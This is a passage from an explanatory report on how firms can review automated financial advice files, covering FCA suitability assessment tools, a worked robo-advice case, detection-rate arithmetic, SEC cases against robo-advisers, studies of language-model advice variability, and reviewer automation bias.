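If a fact is missing from the file, the firm may hold it elsewhere, for example in a server log. The *Instructions for Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)*, which the FCA wrote for pension transfers, tell assessors to consider asking the firm for missing information before they mark a file down. The reviewer can also ring the client to find out how the advice affected them. But if the automated advice tool didn't ask for enough information before giving advice, that remains a finding against it, even if the client supplies the information later.

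The written record should be detailed enough for a second assessor to form a view without going back to the evidence. The FCA's templates require page references. In an automated file, the equivalent is the name of the data field and the software version.

### Suitable, unsuitable and unclear

Reviewers grade advice as suitable, unsuitable or, if the file doesn't contain enough information to tell, unclear. If the file has all the facts but the case is close, they should decide whether the advice is more likely to be suitable or unsuitable. The FCA counts unclear advice as a breach, because a firm that lacked the necessary information had not taken reasonable steps to make sure its advice was suitable.

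The FCA used these grades in *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017). Its assessors read 1,142 files of pension and investment advice that 656 firms had given in 2015. With help from an outside statistician, the FCA drew a random sample of firms, stratified by size, and used a random number generator to pick files from each firm's register of new business. Most firms (481) supplied just one file. The sample had roughly equal numbers of files on investments, building up a pension and taking retirement income, so the FCA weighted the results to match the mix of advice in the market.

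The assessors separately graded disclosure, which is what the firm told the client about its charges and services, the product, and why the advice was suitable. They rated it "uncertain" when they could see that the client had received a document but they had no copy to read themselves.

| | Advice | 95% range | Disclosure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable / acceptable | 93.1% | 91.2–94.7% | 52.9% | 49.0–56.8% |
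| Unsuitable / unacceptable | 4.3% | 3.1–6.0% | 41.7% | 37.9–45.6% |
| Unclear / uncertain | 2.5% | 1.7–3.8% | 5.4% | 3.9–7.5% |

These results show why reviewers should grade suitability and disclosure separately. Only 6.9% of the advice was not graded suitable. Even if all of that advice also had unacceptable disclosure, nearly 35% of all advice was suitable but badly disclosed. A single combined grade would have passed at most 52.9% of cases, and a reader might have concluded that half the country's advisers were giving bad advice. The main problem was in the documents that set out firms' charges. Some quoted very wide ranges, and others gave an hourly rate without estimating the hours. Only six of the 1,142 files contained no information about the cost of the service.

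The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A firm can fix a vague fee document by rewriting it, but it may owe money to a client who bought the wrong product. Separate grades matter even more in automated advice, where every client may get the same fee document. If that document is faulty, every file fails on disclosure, and a reviewer can't tell from a combined grade which clients got the wrong advice.

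Before finalising its results, the FCA sent each firm the detailed findings on its files and invited it to correct factual errors. The FCA received comments from 119 firms and changed its findings for 35 of them. That is a good reason to let the people who run an advice tool comment on a draft finding. They may know, for example, that a field the reviewer took for the client's income holds the household's income.

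The FCA has marked its *Assessing Suitability Review* as historical since August 2025. The review's figures describe the UK market of 2015, when advice came mostly from people, so a robo-adviser shouldn't use the 93.1% suitability rate as a benchmark.

### A worked file

This file comes from the invented firm. The client is 34, rents a flat and has $8,000 in savings. She owes $6,000 on a credit card. She has $300 a month left after living costs, and pays the card interest from that. She chose "grow my savings" from the menu of goals. Asked when she will need the money, she chose "in about 12 months" and typed "bond and moving costs, $5,000". Four of her seven answers to the risk questions were neutral, and the tool scored her as "balanced".

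After reading this much, the reviewer writes: "She should repay the card now, keep the remaining $2,000 in cash and save towards the move. She should not put money she needs next year into share funds."

The reviewer then opens the Statement of Advice, which recommends putting all $8,000 into a fund portfolio with 60% in shares, at a charge of 0.8% a year. It gives three reasons: she wants growth, she has a balanced attitude to risk, and she has the money available. Each reason traces back to one of her answers, but none mentions the card or the 12 months.

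The questionnaire asked for the card balance but not the interest rate, so the reviewer rings the client. She says the rate is 21% and was the same on the day of the advice. The interest comes to $105 a month, or $1,260 a year. The reviewer can now compare her position after a year under each option, assuming the funds grow by 6% before charges, a savings account pays 4%, and she pays only the interest on the card. The calculation leaves out tax and any return on her monthly savings.

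| Option | Savings and funds | Card debt | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | $10,756 | $6,000 | $4,756 |
| Follow the advice, but the portfolio loses 15% | $9,140 | $6,000 | $3,140 |
| Do nothing | $10,660 | $6,000 | $4,660 |
| Repay the card and save | $5,680 | $0 | $5,680 |

Repaying the card leaves her $924 better off than following the advice, and she can still pay for the move. The portfolio would have to return almost 17% in a year after charges to match that. The drawback is that she has only $2,000 in cash at first, though she could borrow on the card again in an emergency.

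The 12-month horizon is a problem even without the debt. The funds are expected to earn $96 more than a savings account, but the client could lose $1,200 or more just before she moves. So if she had said that her card charged no interest until after the move, the reviewer would have dropped the advice to repay it at once, but would still have graded the file "unsuitable".

The table below shows the results of a document checklist next to those of the reviewer's own assessment.

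| Item | Checklist | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Client's facts | Pass: every question answered | The tool recorded the debt but didn't ask the interest rate |
| Goal and timescale | Pass: both on file | She needs $5,000 in 12 months, so share funds are a poor fit |
| Risk profile | Pass: score on file | The score rests mostly on neutral answers, and she can't afford a large loss |
| Scope of advice | Pass: client accepted the limits | Her consent doesn't make the investment suitable |
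| Costs | Pass: fee document sent | The fee is modest, but she goes on paying 21% on the card |
| Reasons | Pass: three given | They leave out the two facts that matter most |
| Alternatives | Not on the list | Repaying the card is clearly better |
| Result | Compliant | Advice unsuitable, disclosure acceptable |

The reviewer's entry might read:

> The advice is unsuitable. The client needs $5,000 for a move in 12 months and owes $6,000 on a card at 21% (rate confirmed by phone). The tool put all her savings into a portfolio with 60% in shares, which is unsuitable for the 12-month timescale alone. Repaying the card would leave her about $920 better off after a year and still let her pay for the move. The disclosure is acceptable because it clearly states the costs, risks and limits of the service. As a separate finding, the questionnaire has no question about card interest rates.

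The firm would probably reply that the client had ticked a box accepting that the tool doesn't advise on debt. This is a serious argument because ASIC approves of a very similar tool in the example of the client with $7,500. But its approval also depends on the tool checking clients' circumstances and turning them away if the funds would not be appropriate for them. The invented tool asked about debt and then ignored the answer. If it had never asked, the firm would have a somewhat better case on the card, although the FCA says that the information an assessor can do without must depend on the client's circumstances, not the firm's. The firm has no such defence on the timescale, because the date a client needs the money is part of any investment advice.

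### How the FCA's tools work

The FCA wrote its first published tool for reviewing advice on defined benefit pension transfers, one of the riskiest decisions in British personal finance. A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income based on salary and years of service. Some members can give it up for a lump sum, which they invest in a pension with no guarantee. In *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice*, the FCA reported much lower rates of suitable advice on these transfers than the 90.9% it had found for retirement income in the 2017 review. It found one suitable recommendation among 32 files from four firms that gave up or restricted their permissions after the FCA intervened.

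The FCA used its Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT) in a 2019 review, published it in 2021 and updated it in 2023, according to its page *Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)* (2021). In this Excel workbook, the assessor first answers ten yes-or-no questions on whether the firm obtained the necessary information, such as the client's objectives, finances and expected spending in retirement. If something is missing, a box turns purple, and the assessor stops and tries to get it. If the firm can't supply it, the assessor may continue only if the file holds enough to conclude that the advice was probably unsuitable. An incomplete file can therefore be graded "unsuitable" but not "suitable".

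The assessor next works through a list of what the FCA calls examples of unsuitability. The transcript of its training video *Completing the suitability tabs* lists 12 for the transfer itself, including a client who will rely on the income from the scheme, one who wants guaranteed returns, and one who could retire early without leaving the scheme. The assessor marks each as present or absent, and a single "yes" produces a suggested result of unsuitable. The assessor then decides whether to accept the suggestion and must give reasons either way. Assessors start from a presumption that a transfer is unsuitable, but the last example covers an adviser who told a client to stay in the scheme when a transfer would have been in the client's best interests.

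Other tabs cover disclosure, clients who insist on going against the advice, and causation (whether the firm's conduct led to the client's decision). Adam Samuel, a compliance consultant whom Lappin (2021) interviewed for *Advisers pick apart FCA pension transfer tool*, would remove the causation tab because he thinks causation is a matter for compensation, not compliance. A file reviewer can reasonably leave causation for later, since advice can be unsuitable even if the client ignored it.

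The Retirement Income Advice Assessment Tool (RIAAT) works in much the same way for advice on drawing on savings in retirement. Its workbook has five tabs, according to the *Instructions for Retirement Income Advice Assessment Tool (RIAAT)*. It drops the causation tab and adds one for the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules on achieving good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA developed RIAAT for a review of retirement income advice. Nucleus reports in *The FCA's thematic review* that 10% of the files in that review lacked key documents. The FCA later used RIAAT to review 28 firms, and record-keeping was again one of the three main themes, along with risk profiling and whether clients' withdrawals were sustainable.

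The investment tool, IAAT, has the same structure and lists ten examples of unsuitability. The worked file would fit at least two of them. The investment doesn't match the client's timescale. It also leaves her with expensive debt, which would come under the last example, a recommendation unsuitable for her objectives or finances "for some other reason". The file would pass a document checklist, but an assessor who filled in the FCA's tool properly would fail it.

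### Can a file pass and still be unsuitable?

The commentator at the insurer BareRock, writing in Financial Reporter, claims to have seen files with unsuitable advice pass DBAAT or RIAAT, and files with easily defended advice fail. Both could easily happen, but the article gives no figures or case details, and BareRock has a commercial interest in firms paying for independent human checks.

Good advice can fail a file review because information is missing or hard to find. In IFA Magazine's *Time has come to embrace fact find says B-Compliant*, the compliance consultancy B-Compliant warns that advisers who record client facts in long notes rather than a structured questionnaire risk a non-compliant rating, because reviewers struggle to find the facts. The FCA partly allows for such cases in RIAAT, where an assessor who has to stop for lack of information can tick a box to say that the risk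 of a poor outcome looks low. Automated files are less likely to fail this way, because the software stores every answer in its own field.

It is harder to see how unsuitable advice could pass. The lists in DBAAT and IAAT both include a catch-all for "some other reason", so an assessor who thinks the advice is wrong can always record it. If unsuitable advice still passes, either the assessor didn't think about the catch-all, the assessor simply accepted the workbook's suggestion, or two competent people disagreed. The first two are failures of the assessor more than of the tool, but a long form can encourage them, because an assessor who has carefully answered "no" nine times may give the tenth answer with less thought.

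Robert Reid, another consultant interviewed by Lappin, found most of DBAAT subjective and "almost like a note-taking exercise", and thought firms would struggle to apply it consistently across cases. He has a point, but reviewers without a form would probably be even less consistent. Rory Percival, a former regulator who built an earlier version of the tool and admits he is biased, says it breaks one big question into a series of possible bad outcomes and tests for each. A reviewer who knows a lot about pensions is then more likely to remember to check the tax as well.

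A structured tool also leaves evidence of how the reviewer reached each rating. In *FCA launches Investment Advice Assessment Tool (IAAT)*, the law firm Kennedys argues that the tool isn't a box-ticking exercise because assessors have to justify their ratings in writing from the client file. Kennedys also expects the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, to rely on it heavily. The FCA has already gone further with DBAAT by putting a modified version into its rules for the compensation scheme for former members of the British Steel pension scheme, in *CONRED 4 Annex 21 BSPS DBAAT and BSPS Redress Calculator Instructions*.

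For automated advice, it seems best for the reviewer to form a view from the client's facts first, then go through the list of examples to catch anything they forgot. If the two disagree, the reviewer should explain why in the record. The firm will also have to add its own questions, because the FCA wrote its tools mainly for files where a person gave the advice. A good first question is "Did the software use this answer?"

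### What the reviewer needs to know

The reviewer must be able to give the advice, or at least to say what good advice would look like. For the worked file, that means knowing how card interest compares with likely investment returns, how far share funds can fall in a year, and how much cash a tenant should keep. A person without this knowledge can complete the checklist column but not the judgement column. Training in a review tool does not replace it. The FCA's two-day course, *Training on the Defined Benefits Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)*, spends half an hour on the basics of a pension transfer and a whole afternoon on judging whether one was suitable. That might be enough to teach an experienced adviser the FCA's method, but it is unlikely to teach anyone else how to advise.

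The reviewer also needs to understand how the software reaches its recommendations. ASIC expects firms to have design documents that set out the algorithm's purpose and scope, with its decision trees or rules where relevant, though it doesn't expect everyone to read computer code. The reviewer should have the version of these documents that applied when the advice was given. They should know which answers affect the recommendation, how the risk score works, and which clients the tool is supposed to turn away.

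In the worked file, the reviewer could run the case again with the debt removed, and then with a horizon of ten years. If a rules-based tool returns the same portfolio each time, neither answer affected this client's recommendation. With a language model, the reviewer would need to run each version several times, because a single changed recommendation might be due to chance.

Few people are good at both judging advice and understanding the system that produced it. If a firm splits the review between an adviser and a system specialist, the two should look at the file together. Otherwise the adviser may dismiss a bad recommendation as an unusual case, and the specialist may see only that the software followed its rules.

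## Which systematic errors file review finds and which it misses

In the worked file, the tool ignored the client's card debt and the date of her move. If a rule in the software caused this, every client in her position got the same bad advice. A systematic error is a fault like this in the rules, data, assumptions or model behaviour. It does more damage than one adviser's mistake, but it appears in many files, so reviewers get more chances to catch it. How much those chances help depends on what evidence of the fault is in each file.

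### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | What the reviewer sees in the file | Why it is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or outdated law | The error itself | The reviewer has to know the right figure |
| A question the tool never asks | Nothing | The reviewer has to think of the question |
| A flawed assumption, or a tilt towards certain products | Advice that looks reasonable | Every other file looks the same |
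| A fault in a rare branch | The error itself, but in very few files | The sample may not contain one |
| A fault in execution after the advice | Sound advice | The evidence is in other records |

Suppose the yearly limit on tax-free saving rises from $3,000 to $3,500 and nobody updates the example firm's tool. The old limit appears in the Statement of Advice, so a reviewer who knows the new one will probably notice. A reviewer can also catch an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation.

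A missing question is harder to notice. If the invented tool had never asked about debts, the worked file would have described a tenant with $8,000 in savings and $300 a month to spare, without mentioning her credit card debt. The reviewer could still have failed the advice because of the tenant's deadline, but the same advice to a client with the same debt and no deadline would have passed.

Now suppose the tool assumes that savings grow by 7% a year after charges. It projects that a client who saves $300 a month will have about $156,000 in 20 years. At 4%, which may be more realistic for a cautious portfolio, she would have about $110,000. Nothing in her file looks odd, and a reviewer who has already read 40 files with the same 7% is unlikely to question it. A tool that always picks the firm's own funds is similarly hard to detect, because a single recommendation is easy to defend and the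 pattern appears only when somebody counts them all.

A reviewer would often recognise a fault in a rare branch, but may never draw a file that contains it. Sampling by branch deals with that problem, but it doesn't help reviewers find faults in execution, because the advice file usually ends when the Statement of Advice goes out. If the order system then buys the wrong fund, the reviewer sees only the sound advice and correctly grades it as suitable.

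### Why more files don't cure a blind spot

The sampling formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance that a random sample of n files contains at least one faulty file, where p is the share of cases with the fault. It assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. Let r be the recognition rate, which is the probability that a reviewer who reads a file with a given type of fault recognises it as a fault. (A firm can estimate r by planting files with known faults among the real ones.)

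For some faults, a reviewer either always catches them or always misses them. Someone who hasn't heard about the new tax limit will pass the first file with the old limit, and the tenth. For such faults, r is the chance that the firm's reviewer is a person who knows. To find the fault, the firm needs a faulty file in the sample and a reviewer who recognises it, so the two probabilities multiply:

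r × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The part in brackets can approach 1 but not exceed it, so the chance of detection never exceeds r. If a fault affects 0.5% of the invented firm's cases, a random sample of 200 files has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty file. With r = 0.6, the reviewer recognises the fault in 60% of those samples, so the firm has about a 38% chance of detecting it.

Other misses are lapses of attention, and each faulty file gives the reviewer a fresh chance. A randomly drawn file is then both faulty and recognised with probability r × p, and the chance of at least one such file is:

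1 − (1 − rp)^n

With the same numbers, this gives about 45%. The difference is small at 200 files and grows as the sample does:

| Random files read | Reviewer always catches the fault or always misses it | Misses independent from file to file |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 45% |
| 600 | 57% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 99.8% |

A sample of 200 contains one faulty file on average, so a reviewer who misses the fault will rarely see it again, and it hardly matters whether the miss was a lapse or a blind spot. A sample of 2,000 contains about ten. An attentive reviewer with occasional lapses will almost certainly catch at least one of them, but a reviewer with a blind spot will pass them all. The firm would pay for 900 more hours of reading and still have a 40% chance of learning nothing about this fault.

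The independence assumption fits slips such as a misread digit, or a contradiction between two answers on different pages. The fixed ceiling fits outdated law, missing questions, shared assumptions and product tilts, because whatever made a reviewer miss them in one file is still there in the next. For a fault in execution, r is zero for anyone who reads only the advice file. Many faults probably fall between independence and the fixed ceiling. A reviewer may overlook an assumption 40 times and question it on the 41st, perhaps after talking to a colleague. As long as the average recognition rate is 0.6, the chance of finding the fault in a sample of 200 files is between 38% and 45%.

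When a fault affects every client, p is 1 and any sample contains it. The chance of detecting it after one file is then r, the chance that the reviewer recognises the fault. If the reviewer has a blind spot, meaning that someone who misses the fault in one file will miss it in all of them, the chance is still r after 200 files.

A second reviewer can raise the maximum chance of detection. If two people each have a 60% chance of knowing about the fault, and those chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them knows. Splitting the 200 files between them raises the chance of detection from 38% to about 42% with no extra reading. The gain would be smaller for two reviewers who took the same course and worked at the same firm, because they probably have many of the same gaps in their knowledge.

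### What the FCA found at ten automated services

The FCA's *Automated investment services* (2018) covers seven firms that managed clients' portfolios online and three that gave one-off advice with no human adviser. The FCA judged the services themselves, including the questions they asked clients, against its suitability rules. The paper gives no error rates and describes frequency only in words such as "some" and "many".

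The problems at the three advice firms were mostly missing questions. Some of their services didn't gather enough information about clients' debts and other outgoings, and relied on assumptions instead. Some of the portfolio managers never asked about clients' knowledge and experience because they thought their service suited everybody. A reviewer inside one of these firms could easily have read hundreds of files without noticing what was missing, since the client had answered every question on the form. The FCA's staff started from a list of what the rules require a firm to know, which is probably why they saw the gaps. A firm's own reviewers could do the same by writing down what they would ask a client before they look at the questionnaire.

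The FCA also found problems that arose between the advice and the trade. Some clients ended up with a different transaction from the one the tool had recommended. Some tools let clients disregard the advice without any warning, so it was unclear whether the client had acted on advice at all. Sometimes an adviser stepped in and left no record of what they had done. A file reviewer could have spotted these cases only if the file included the trade.

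Managers at the advice firms received regular reports on compliance, marketing, operations and risk. The FCA told firms to consider how they review the outcomes of the service, including whether they test it enough and what they do about unsuitable recommendations. It sent feedback letters to all ten firms, and many then made significant changes.

### Wealthfront, Schwab and Betterment

Three cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against robo-advisers give more detail. The robo-advisers managed clients' money continuously, so the cases are not perfect examples of one-off advice. Wealthfront and Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings. The facts below come from the SEC, but the claims about what a file reviewer would have seen are inferences from those facts.

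Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against other gains or income. If the client buys the same investment within 30 days, American tax law treats this as a wash sale and the client loses the benefit for that year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales, but its software was not programmed to do so. At least 31% of the accounts in the programme had wash sales, although these made up only about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated failings in its advertising.

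Wealthfront would not have needed a large sample to find this fault. With 31% of accounts affected, a random sample of ten would have included at least one affected account about 98% of the time. But a reviewer would have had to read the clients' trading histories. Their advice files would presumably have contained a sensible recommendation and Wealthfront's assurance about monitoring, so reviewing more of those files would not have helped.

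*Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (SEC, 2022) describes charges against three Schwab subsidiaries over how heavily they tilted robo-adviser clients' portfolios toward cash from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab's own analyses showed that this allocation would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the clients they had harmed.

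Cash in a portfolio usually looks prudent, so a reviewer could have read one of these files and seen the cash as protection against losses. To recognise the fault, they would have needed to compare the portfolio with a similar one that held less cash, and to ask who benefited from the difference. Schwab had made that comparison, but probably no one put it in clients' files. With it, a reviewer could have found the problem in a single file.

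The SEC (2021) brought a similar case against SoFi Wealth, which moved about 20,000 client accounts out of other companies' exchange-traded funds and into two new funds from its own parent company. Each file would again have shown a fairly ordinary fund, but a table of the funds the firm bought that day would have made its preference for its parent's funds obvious.

Betterment is the most useful of the three cases because it had several faults at once. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) gives the number of accounts and the amount for each fault. The averages in the last column are the amounts divided by the number of accounts.

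| Fault | Accounts or clients that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scanned accounts every other day, while Betterment told clients it did so daily | about 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | at least 3,200 | $1 million | $310 |
| Two coding errors that switched harvesting off | at least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

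Betterment paid a $9 million penalty. In an online statement reported by the trade publication PLANADVISER, the firm said the problem involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100. That is plausible, since most of the affected clients were in the first row. But the median client's loss is a poor guide to the coding errors, which affected far fewer clients and cost each of them about 20 times as much.

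One of those errors affected over 600 accounts held in the name of a joint trust. From November 2015 to June 2018, the software left harvesting off for these accounts even though the clients had switched it on. By January 2023, over 275,000 accounts had switched harvesting on at some point. If 600 of them had the fault, a random sample of 200 would have had about a 35% chance of including at least one. The true chance would have been somewhat better, because there were fewer accounts in 2018. A sample drawn by type of account would have included some. Even then, the reviewer would have seen a client who had asked for harvesting and was eligible for it. A better sample alone would not have been enough, because the fault was in execution as well as being limited to a rare type of account.

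Counting harvested losses by account type could have revealed the error, because joint trusts would have had none. However, the SEC also found that from March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment had no accurate record of which clients had switched harvesting on, so nobody could then have reliably compared what clients had asked for with what they got.

Betterment's engineers set the limits in the second row deliberately. They restricted harvesting where two portfolios used the same funds, to protect clients from wash sales. The mistake was not telling the clients. According to the SEC, until April 2021 Betterment lacked adequate procedures to ensure that the engineers who changed the algorithms talked to the compliance staff who reviewed what clients were told. A file reviewer who never speaks to the engineers would probably miss this kind of fault too.

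### What changes with a language model

A language model may show a fault in one run and not in the next. Several tests of language models on personal finance, published in 2026, used general-purpose models directly, so an advice firm's own product may behave better or worse.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave 952 of the resulting sets of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and used a second model to convert its written advice into numbers. When they ran each prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a client who gets 60% in one run could easily get 53% or 67% in another. Repeating only the conversion to numbers gave a figure of 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from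 the advice. A file reviewer would see only one of these recommendations and, for many clients, would rightly pass either 53% or 67%, because both are defensible.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured much less randomness. When they asked seven models the same question twice, the recommended stock share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average. They gave the models short structured profiles and asked for a single number, whereas the other study used whatever prompts people chose to write. The two studies also used different models and measures of variation, so the comparison isn't clean, but a firm that lets clients describe their lives in their own words should probably expect more variation.

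The main finding of Bakshi and colleagues is about clients, who are also inconsistent. In the survey they used, 41% of American households gave a different answer about their willingness to take risk in 2009 than they had in 2007. They gave the models 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer. The recommended stock share moved by an average of 10.5 points for the steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 16.3 for the least steady, Mistral Large 4. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points.

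Some of those people had surely changed their minds for good reason, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But answers given six months apart in a European study, with no crisis in between, still moved the advice by 11 to 18 points. The paper doesn't claim that the models advise worse than people do, or that the swings harmed anyone. File review would not catch these swings, though. A reviewer who traces a recommendation back to "willing to take substantial risks" can confirm that the reason matches the answer, but can't see that the client might have ticked a different box a month earlier.

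In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented clients. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the results and see which facts drove the advice. For most of the language models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income counted for little. The full-size GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo warn that heavy reliance on risk tolerance is hard to detect by spot-checking single outputs, because each recommendation is coherent by itself. They deliberately made the clients' traits unrelated, so these percentages could differ among real clients, whose age and savings tend to go together.

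A model may also respond to facts that it should ignore. Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. "I am a woman" lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point. Labels for race made almost no difference. A reviewer could not notice a half-point difference in one client's file and would struggle to find it even by reading 200.

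Accuracy also varies by topic. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested six commercial models on personal finance questions. The models got between 37% and 84% right on debt and mortgages, and between 65% and 100% on retirement planning. The debt scores are rough, because they are all multiples of one in 19, which suggests a set of only 19 questions. A firm that groups its sample by topic has reason, given such results, to read more debt cases.

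*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends fixing the exact model version where the model's supplier allows it, and repeating a standard set of tests after any change, to guard against silent updates. These precautions are sensible, but they can't help with a change that the supplier neither announces nor labels.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness. Temperature controls how freely a model varies its wording. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested a setting of zero on tasks such as summarising financial documents and got identical outputs from some types of model but not others. GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set the temperature to zero. Bakshi and colleagues found that setting it to zero made no detectable difference to how far the advice moved when the risk answer changed, so a model that gives the same output every time can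 still give one of the client's answers far too much weight.

A reviewer who finds bad advice from a language model should rerun the case several times before calling it a fluke. If the model gives the bad advice in 30% of runs, ten reruns will show it at least once 97% of the time. If it does so in 5%, ten reruns will show it only 40% of the time, so a clean set of reruns is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

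### Controls that cover the blind spots

The firm can cover much of what file review misses with five other controls, and most of them are cheaper than reading files.

| Blind spot | Control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing questions and rare branches | Scenario tests | They cover only what somebody thought of |
| Answers that the tool ignores or overweights | Paired clients who differ in one fact | They don't show which recommendation is right |
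| Product tilts, shared assumptions and model updates | Distributions of recommendations across all clients | The firm needs something to compare them with |
| Faults in execution | Reconciliation of advice with trades | It doesn't test whether the advice was good |
| Faults that nobody thought to test for | Complaints and clients' questions | They arrive late |

In a scenario test, staff enter an invented client's details into the tool and compare the result with advice an expert wrote beforehand. One scenario for each of the invented firm's 20 branches would cover the rare branches, which random sampling often misses. To find a missing question, the tester should start from a page describing a person's life rather than from the questionnaire. If the page mentions a card debt at 21% and the tool has nowhere to enter it, the tester finds the gap in minutes.

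Someone other than the file reviewer should write at least some of the scenarios, or the tests will have the reviewer's blind spots. If the system uses a language model, the firm should run each scenario several times and repeat the set on a schedule, in case the supplier has changed something.

In a paired test, the firm submits the same client twice with one fact changed, such as the card debt in the worked file. An adviser should write down beforehand whether the change ought to affect the advice. Expensive debt should affect it, but the client's name should not. Bakshi and colleagues suggest using answers that a firm's returning clients gave on two occasions, because tests with fixed invented clients don't show how much the advice depends on an unreliable answer.

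The same pairs can test a proposed fix. Bakshi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that the risk answer was not very reliable. The advice became steadier for most models, but clients who had refused all risk were now advised to put 22% in stocks instead of 4%. In a separate scripted test, the adviser asked the client to clarify a changed answer. When the client said it had been a mistake, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. Real clients will be less clear than scripted ones, but asking for clarification seems much safer than adding the warning.

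A handful of pairs is enough to show a large effect, but detecting a small one takes thousands. If single recommendations have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the firm needs roughly 2,300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between the labels for men and women. That is far too many for people to read, but software can process them overnight. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for 47,264 requests to the models, or about $10 for 2,300 pairs, although longer answers would cost more.

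A distribution of all the recommendations has no sampling error because it includes every case. Choukhmane and colleagues found that 31% of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10%, and that over 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of the client's assets, which echoes a popular rule of thumb. A reviewer who finds a 4% withdrawal in one retired client's file will see textbook advice, because only the whole distribution shows that the model gives nearly everyone much the same advice.

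The invented firm could count its recommendations each week by fund, branch, type of client and software version. A sudden change in the share going to stocks might be the first sign of a supplier's update. A fault present since launch causes no sudden change, so the firm also needs an outside comparison, such as other firms' portfolios for similar clients. The 7% growth assumption would look stable from week to week, so someone who didn't set it should compare it with published forecasts at least once a year.

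Software reconciles advice with trades by matching each recommendation to the client's instruction and then to what the firm bought or sold. Many mismatches will be innocent because clients may ignore advice, but the firm should have a record that they chose to and that the tool warned them. A person needs to check the remaining mismatches. For a continuing service, the firm should also compare its promises with its system logs. Anyone checking a single week of logs would have seen that Betterment's software was scanning each account every other day.

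Complaints reveal some of the remaining errors. Betterment learned of one coding error from a client's question and of the other from an outside adviser's. By then, one had lasted more than two and a half years and the other nearly three. Few clients would notice a missing $76 in tax benefits, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Firms should log questions as well as formal complaints, and ask each time whether other clients could have the same problem. According to the SEC, Betterment fixed the joint-trust error soon after the client's question but told none of the other clients, because it wrongly concluded that the error hadn't harmed them. Whom to compensate is a separate decision. Sorting complaints by branch and software version also helps. At the invented firm, three complaints in a year would mean little among 20,000 clients, but if all three came from a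 branch of 100, that would be a good reason to read the branch's files the same day.

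## How well reviewers find errors and how to measure it

The recognition rate of 0.6 in the detection formula was invented, and most firms probably don't know their own. They can measure it without much extra reading, but the right test depends on why competent reviewers miss faults. Reviewers tend to agree with the machine, they overlook rare faults, and what they count as a fault can change as the files improve. (Pressure from managers to pass files is a separate problem.) Psychologists have studied all three tendencies, mostly in doctors, students and people searching for objects in images. None of the experiments below used advice files, so the results apply only partly to file review.

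### Agreeing with the machine

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

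| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but that could make people check it less. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

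Language models seem to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

Other studies have found a much weaker effect, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to get through it quickly. The evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found fairly low rates of automation bias when it compared cadets at the US military academy with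 the general public. Participants answered first, then saw an AI suggestion. They switched to a wrong suggestion 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other.

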